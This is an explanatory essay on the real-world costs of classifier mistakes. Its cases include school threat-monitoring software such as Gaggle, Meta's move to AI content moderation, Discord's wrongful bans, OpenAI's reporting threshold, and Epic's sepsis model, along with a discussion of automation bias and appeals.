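Using a single figure for the harm of a missed threat can also hide enormous differences, because one may lead to several deaths while most lead to nothing. Lombardo and colleagues simulated this problem for companies that try to predict which customers will leave. Weighted accuracy, which uses average costs, ranked the results well in most cases but became unreliable when about 2% of customers or fewer brought in more than 60% of the revenue. These findings may be too optimistic for a school, because the simulated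 mistakes fell on customers at random, while a real classifier may be more likely to miss the most dangerous threats. This could happen, for example, if pupils who mean what they write use calmer language than pupils who are showing off.

The school case differs from the medical one because the two kinds of error harm different people. A man deciding whether to have a biopsy faces both the risk of a missed cancer and the harm of an unnecessary procedure, so the threshold can reflect his own priorities. In the school, a false alarm harms the pupil who made the joke, while a miss harms other people. No one pupil's preferences can settle how many wrongful suspensions are worth one prevented attack, and the pupils most likely to be suspended by mistake may have had no say in that decision.

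## What has happened when classifiers informed costly decisions?

Thousands of American school districts run software much like the threat filter at the invented school in the worked examples. Products such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert scan what pupils write on school accounts and devices, and alert officials to possible violence, self-harm or bullying. The Associated Press investigation *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) examined what happens after these alerts.

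### Jokes, homework and arrests

In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee was chatting with classmates through her school email account. Her friends had teased her that day about her tan and called her Mexican, which she isn't. When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." The school's monitoring software flagged the message, and police arrested her that morning. According to her mother and a lawsuit by her parents, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and she spent the night in a cell. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation.

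People made every decision after the software flagged the message. A Tennessee law passed that year requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which discourages a school from first asking a pupil's friends what she meant. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that the school hadn't used the product as intended. He said it is meant to find early warning signs before a problem reaches the police, and that he wished the school had treated the message as a "teachable moment". But a company that sells threat alerts in a state with such a law can expect some alerts to reach the police.

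Lurye also describes a girl in Florida who joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's software detected the joke, the company alerted the FBI, and police arrested her at school within hours. These cases show that a misread joke can get a child jailed, but not how often this happens, because reporters look for the worst cases and most false alarms never become news.

The Gaggle software sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be nonissues, according to records that the Associated Press obtained, so the software's precision was a little over one third. More than 200 of the false alarms, roughly a quarter, came from homework. One student said the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

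That precision is far higher than the 1% in the invented example, but officials in Lawrence apparently counted any alert that deserved their attention as real, while the example counted only planned attacks. They say the software has also detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If so, it may well have saved lives, but without a list of these cases, nobody outside the district can judge how serious they were or whether a teacher or friend would have noticed anyway.

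The Lawrence records can't show how many pupils in danger the software missed, so its recall is unknown. The false positive rate is also unknown, because calculating it requires the number of harmless documents and messages the software scanned. Lurye reports that the companies don't disclose their rates of false alerts, so there is no vendor's figure to compare with the district's count.

In Polk County, Florida, the school safety program received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, and these led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations, about one for every seven alerts. A hospital stay may save a suicidal pupil, but it may also traumatise one who was never in danger, and the count doesn't show how often each happened. Polk County has more than 100,000 students but reported only about 125 alerts a year, while Lawrence received more than 1,200 in ten months. The number of alerts probably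 depends heavily on the software's settings and on which alerts a district passes on, so one district's experience is a poor guide to another's.

### Meta's own figures

Social media companies publish more about their errors than school vendors do. According to Daily Voice's *Moderation Mess*, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, admitted in December 2024 that Facebook and Instagram too often removed harmless posts and penalised people unfairly. A year later, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* gave the company's first worldwide figures for precision, the share of removals that were correct: more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Up to roughly one removal in ten was therefore a mistake.

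The same report also says that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. This much lower rate counts the same mistakes but divides them by everything people posted, which was hundreds of billions of items in three months. For every 100 billion items, 0.1% would be 100 million wrongful removals. The true number may be far lower, but it could still be very large.

These figures are more useful than a benchmark score because they describe decisions that Meta made. However, they combine the mistakes of people and software, and Meta measured them itself. They also leave out harmful posts that stayed up. For those, Meta estimates prevalence, or how common violating content is in samples that reviewers label. In the third quarter of 2025, prevalence rose for nudity, graphic violence and, on Facebook, bullying. Meta attributes this largely to changes in how it trains reviewers, which affected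 how they labelled the samples, so much of the rise may not reflect a change in what people posted.

A three-month average can also hide a short failure. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the rate of mistakes was steady in the last quarter of 2025, except that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for "a very brief period". The report doesn't say how many days the increase lasted or how many people lost posts or accounts.

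### Thirteen percent fewer mistakes

In March 2026, Meta announced in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* that it would hand much more of this work to newer AI systems. It reported that in early tests these systems had caught twice as much illicit sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and had stopped 5,000 attempted scams a day that no team had caught. Meta said it would compare each system with its most experienced reviewers and rely on it only after it had consistently done better than existing methods. Most of the published examples concern scams, impersonation and solicitation. A false web address is evidence of fraud regardless of the writer's tone, so good results on these tasks are weak evidence of how well the systems would judge satire or political argument.

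The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times report, says language models had replaced about half of all requests for human moderation at Meta, and the company planned to replace more than 90% for some kinds of content. Meta said its models made 13% fewer mistakes than people and caught 10% more real violations. Employees told the newspaper that the models also blocked or hid harmless posts.

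On 25 November 2026, the Guardian published further accounts from anonymous Meta employees. They said layoffs had cut some moderation teams by half or two thirds, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), a summary of the report. They also said the systems handle nuance poorly, especially outside English, and often remove posts that break no rule. Meta repeated its 13% figure and denied that it enforces its rules according to people's politics.

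The employees and the company could both be right. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) found no description of how Meta ran its tests, what it counted as a mistake or which languages it included, and no independent check. Suppose Meta tested people and the new system on the same posts, with these invented results:

| | Human reviewers' mistakes | New system's mistakes |
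|---|---|---|
| English posts | 900 | 670 |
| Posts in other languages | 100 | 200 |
| All posts | 1,000 | 870 |

The system makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but twice as many outside English. Meta's two published results suggest that its gains vary. Mistakes on sexual solicitation fell by over 60%. If Meta included that category in the 13% average, mistakes on the rest of the content must have fallen by less than 13%, and mistakes on some kinds may have increased.

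The average also doesn't account for the number of decisions. Software is cheaper than people, so Meta can review more posts. If it made 20% more decisions and each was 13% less likely to be wrong, it would make about 4% more mistakes. A system that misreads a joke will also probably misread it whenever somebody reposts it, whereas a second human reviewer might understand a joke that the first one misread.

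Even a uniform 13% improvement would reduce the share of mistakes among Facebook's removals only from about 10% to 8.7%. A wrongly removed holiday photo may count the same in that figure as the permanent loss of an account that someone's business depends on.

### Counting complaints

The Guardian's report also includes figures from Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship. The group recorded 210 cases on Meta's platforms in 2025 and many more in the first half of 2026, though reports of the 2026 figure differ. Infobae reports 657 incidents across all platforms, 514 of them on Meta's. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* reports that all 657 were on Meta's platforms.

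Either figure would be a steep rise, but Meta's mistakes may not have increased by the same factor. More people may have heard of the group, or it may have searched harder for cases. Some recorded cases may also not have been mistakes, or not have involved a classifier. Arab48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) includes Meta's reply that it removed most of the accounts in Brazil to comply with court orders or election rules. It also reports that the system combines language models with older classifiers and is opaque even to Meta's employees, so they may not be able to tell which part caused a given removal.

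Better evidence may come from the Oversight Board, which Meta set up as an independent reviewer of its moderation decisions. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed the possible benefits of the new systems but warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humor and coded language. They asked Meta to audit the systems' actual performance regularly and publish its test results. In October, the Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced a study of such systems across the industry. The study will draw on confidential early access to Meta's systems, so its report may contain few figures that outsiders can check.

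### Banned for a picture of a grid

Some wrongful decisions don't involve misread meaning. The chat platform Discord banned thousands of people for posting harmless images between May 2026 and the discovery of a bug some months later. Windows Central quotes the company's figure of around 8,200 accounts, plus 200 more in a single weekend. Some of the images showed inventories from the game Minecraft, which are grids of small pictures.

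Discord's software compares uploads with known harmful material, and images of grids, such as Minecraft inventories, looked similar enough to match. The company expects such false positives and says that an employee always reviews flagged content before Discord takes any action. The software should only have paused the user's uploads during the review, but according to Discord's statement, which GMX also quotes, a bug banned the user instead and then prevented the ban from lifting automatically. A user could therefore remain banned even after an employee had cleared the image.

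A test of the image matcher would have counted each of these as a false positive, which a person could easily correct, but the bug turned each one into a ban. Discord has apologised and unbanned everyone affected. It hasn't said what share of its matches are wrong, so the 8,400 bans measure the damage from the bug and can't be used to judge how accurate the matching is.

### Threats that stayed up

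Someone harmed by a false alarm can usually complain, but a missed threat may go unnoticed unless the person it targets finds it or somebody gets hurt.

The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) describes two Instagram posts that showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face. Meta's rules forbid such visual threats, but the company didn't review the posts promptly. The journalist complained to Meta employees she knew. After their first request for a review, Meta removed a different post, which called her a "whore", and left the threats up. Meta identified the threats only after a second request, and then permanently disabled the account, which had more than 70,000 followers.

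Meta had removed two other posts from the account shortly after they appeared, one with an anti-gay slur and one with a sexual image. This is what one would expect from a system that recognises forbidden words and nudity better than wordless threats. But the Board didn't say in its decision whether a classifier had scored the bullseye posts, so the cause could also have been a long queue or a careless reviewer. Whatever the cause, the first internal review didn't lead Meta to the most dangerous posts on the account.

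Jokes and coded language can also hide abuse. CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, told the Oversight Board about an AI-generated video of Hitler dancing at Auschwitz, with the text "- 6 million" followed by a juice box emoji. "Juice" sounds like "Jews". A system that treats jokes and emoji as signs of harmless banter would raise fewer false alarms about pupils but could let through posts like this one.

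### A flagged conversation and a decision not to call the police

A chatbot company faces the school's problem on a much larger scale. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI had identified the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 through its efforts to detect abuse, and had banned it for violating its rules. The company had considered telling the Canadian police but decided that the account's activity didn't meet its threshold of an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others.

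OpenAI had detected the account, so this wasn't a classifier's miss. People then had to decide whether violent messages showed a real plan, and they set a high bar for involving the police. OpenAI has since changed its criteria and told the Canadian government that it would have reported the account under the new ones.

The shooting alone doesn't show that the old threshold was wrong. To judge that, one would need to know how many other accounts looked equally alarming in June 2025 but belonged to people who never hurt anyone. A lower threshold would mean reporting more of those people to the police, which can have consequences like those in the Tennessee case. Nobody knows whether a report eight months earlier would have prevented the shooting.

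### The sepsis model

Unlike all these cases, a sepsis model used in hospitals has both a developer's accuracy figure and an independent measurement of the same thing. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics can save a patient. Epic, which makes medical records software, sold hospitals a model that repeatedly calculates each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic's documentation reported a ROC AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

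Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured a ROC AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. At the threshold they examined, which was within Epic's recommended range:

- The model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total.
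- It caught 843 of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis, a recall of 33%.
- Only 12% of its flags were correct.
- It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics in time. These are the patients whom an alert could most obviously have helped.

Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to adjust the model before they use it. A better threshold could have improved the trade-off between misses and false alarms, but it could not have raised the ROC AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

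Part of the gap may come from the information the model relies on. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested it on about 77,000 patients, also at Michigan. Using predictions from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. This fell to 62% with only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% with only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture. Doctors order that test when they already suspect a serious infection. The model seems to have learned partly from doctors' suspicions, so its score over the whole stay overstates how useful it is to a doctor who doesn't yet suspect an infection.

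A weak model can still help in the right setting. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration Using a Provider and Pharmacist Facing Sepsis Early Warning System* (Tarabichi et al., 2022) reports a randomised trial of Epic's alerts in an emergency department. Staff and a pharmacist saw the alerts for about half of the 598 patients. Those patients typically received antibiotics 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. The model's accuracy alone would not have predicted this benefit, which came from the alerts together with people who were ready to act on them.

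Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients. This should reduce the effect of distribution shift between hospitals. But the model may then perform differently in each one, so each hospital still needs to test it, even if it did well in another.

### Does a human reviewer make the mistakes harmless?

Companies often answer worries about classifiers by saying that a person makes the important decisions. Meta says this about appeals against disabled accounts, and Discord about flagged images. Human review can help, because staff who know a pupil can recognise a joke that a stranger wouldn't understand, and a counsellor's visit does less harm than an arrest. But it depends on the reviewer judging the case correctly, and seeing the classifier's answer can make that harder.

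Automation bias is people's tendency to trust an automated suggestion too much. They may accept a wrong suggestion despite evidence against it, or overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, both the least and the most experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got only 20% right and the most experienced 46%.

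All of these radiologists were trained to read the scans in front of them. The experiment was small, and doctors might be more careful with real patients. But if a wrong suggestion can mislead experts about a scan they can see, a wrong alert marked "threat" can probably mislead a school official.

Frequent false alarms can have the opposite effect, because people learn to dismiss them. In the invented school's better case, the classifier catches 95 of 100 threats and raises 8,190 false alarms. If reviewers correctly dismiss 95% of the false alarms, about 410 harmless messages still lead to action. If they also dismiss 10% of the real threats the classifier flagged, the classifier and reviewers together catch about 86 threats instead of 95.

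Lawrence may show how many false alarms get past human reviewers. According to an earlier investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press, Gaggle's employees check what its algorithm flags before the company alerts a school. If they did so for Lawrence, the district's false alarms are the ones that remained after this check. The employees don't know the pupils and have roughly the same information as the classifier. Annotators in the same position missed 30% of the sarcastic tweets in Oprea and Magdy's study.

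Review also has to happen before the harm. In Lawrence, Gaggle flagged photographs from one class as possible nudity, and officials called the students in. The software had already deleted the pictures from the students' online storage, and the students could prove the mistake only because some had kept copies. The district later changed the settings to reduce false alerts. In the Tennessee case, several people could have concluded that a girl was joking, but she spent the night in a cell before her parents could speak to her.

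Reviewers who see only flagged cases can't correct cases the classifier missed, so they also need to receive unflagged ones through random checks or user reports. The threatened journalist got a second review because she knew people at Meta. An employee quoted in Știrile ProTV's *Avertisment din interiorul Meta* says that even people with such contacts now struggle to reach anyone who can help with a case that needs careful judgement.

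### What appeals can and can't correct

An appeal lets the user supply facts that the classifier lacked, such as who the joke was for, but it works only if somebody considers them. Repro Uncensored knew of 296 appeals among its cases and could document a response to 98, about a third. Infobae notes that nobody knows whether a person wrote those responses. The other users may have received replies that they never reported to the group.

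The Oversight Board received more than 750 eligible public comments on its account case. Many commenters said that Meta had disabled their accounts for child sexual exploitation although they had never posted anything related to it. Many also believed that software had rejected their appeals without human review. Meta says that people make the final decision on such appeals. The comments are not enough to establish who is right, because users don't see who or what decides, and people whose appeals succeed have less reason to write to the Board. The Board recommends that companies tell users what part automation played, let them explain in writing why a decision was wrong, and prioritize human review in borderline cases.

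The share of successful appeals wouldn't measure a classifier's error rate either. People who lost a business account will probably appeal more often than people who lost one comment, and some who broke the rules will appeal too. A company could instead ask experienced reviewers to judge a random sample of all cases, including posts the classifier let pass, without seeing its decisions. This would measure both kinds of mistake and avoid automation bias.

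Fewer human decisions could also make later mistakes harder to notice. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that Meta trained its moderation models partly on human reviewers' decisions in appeals. If software takes over most of the reviewing, the company will have fewer new human decisions to learn from when slang or politics change. If it trains new models on the old models' decisions instead, the new models may learn to misread the same jokes.
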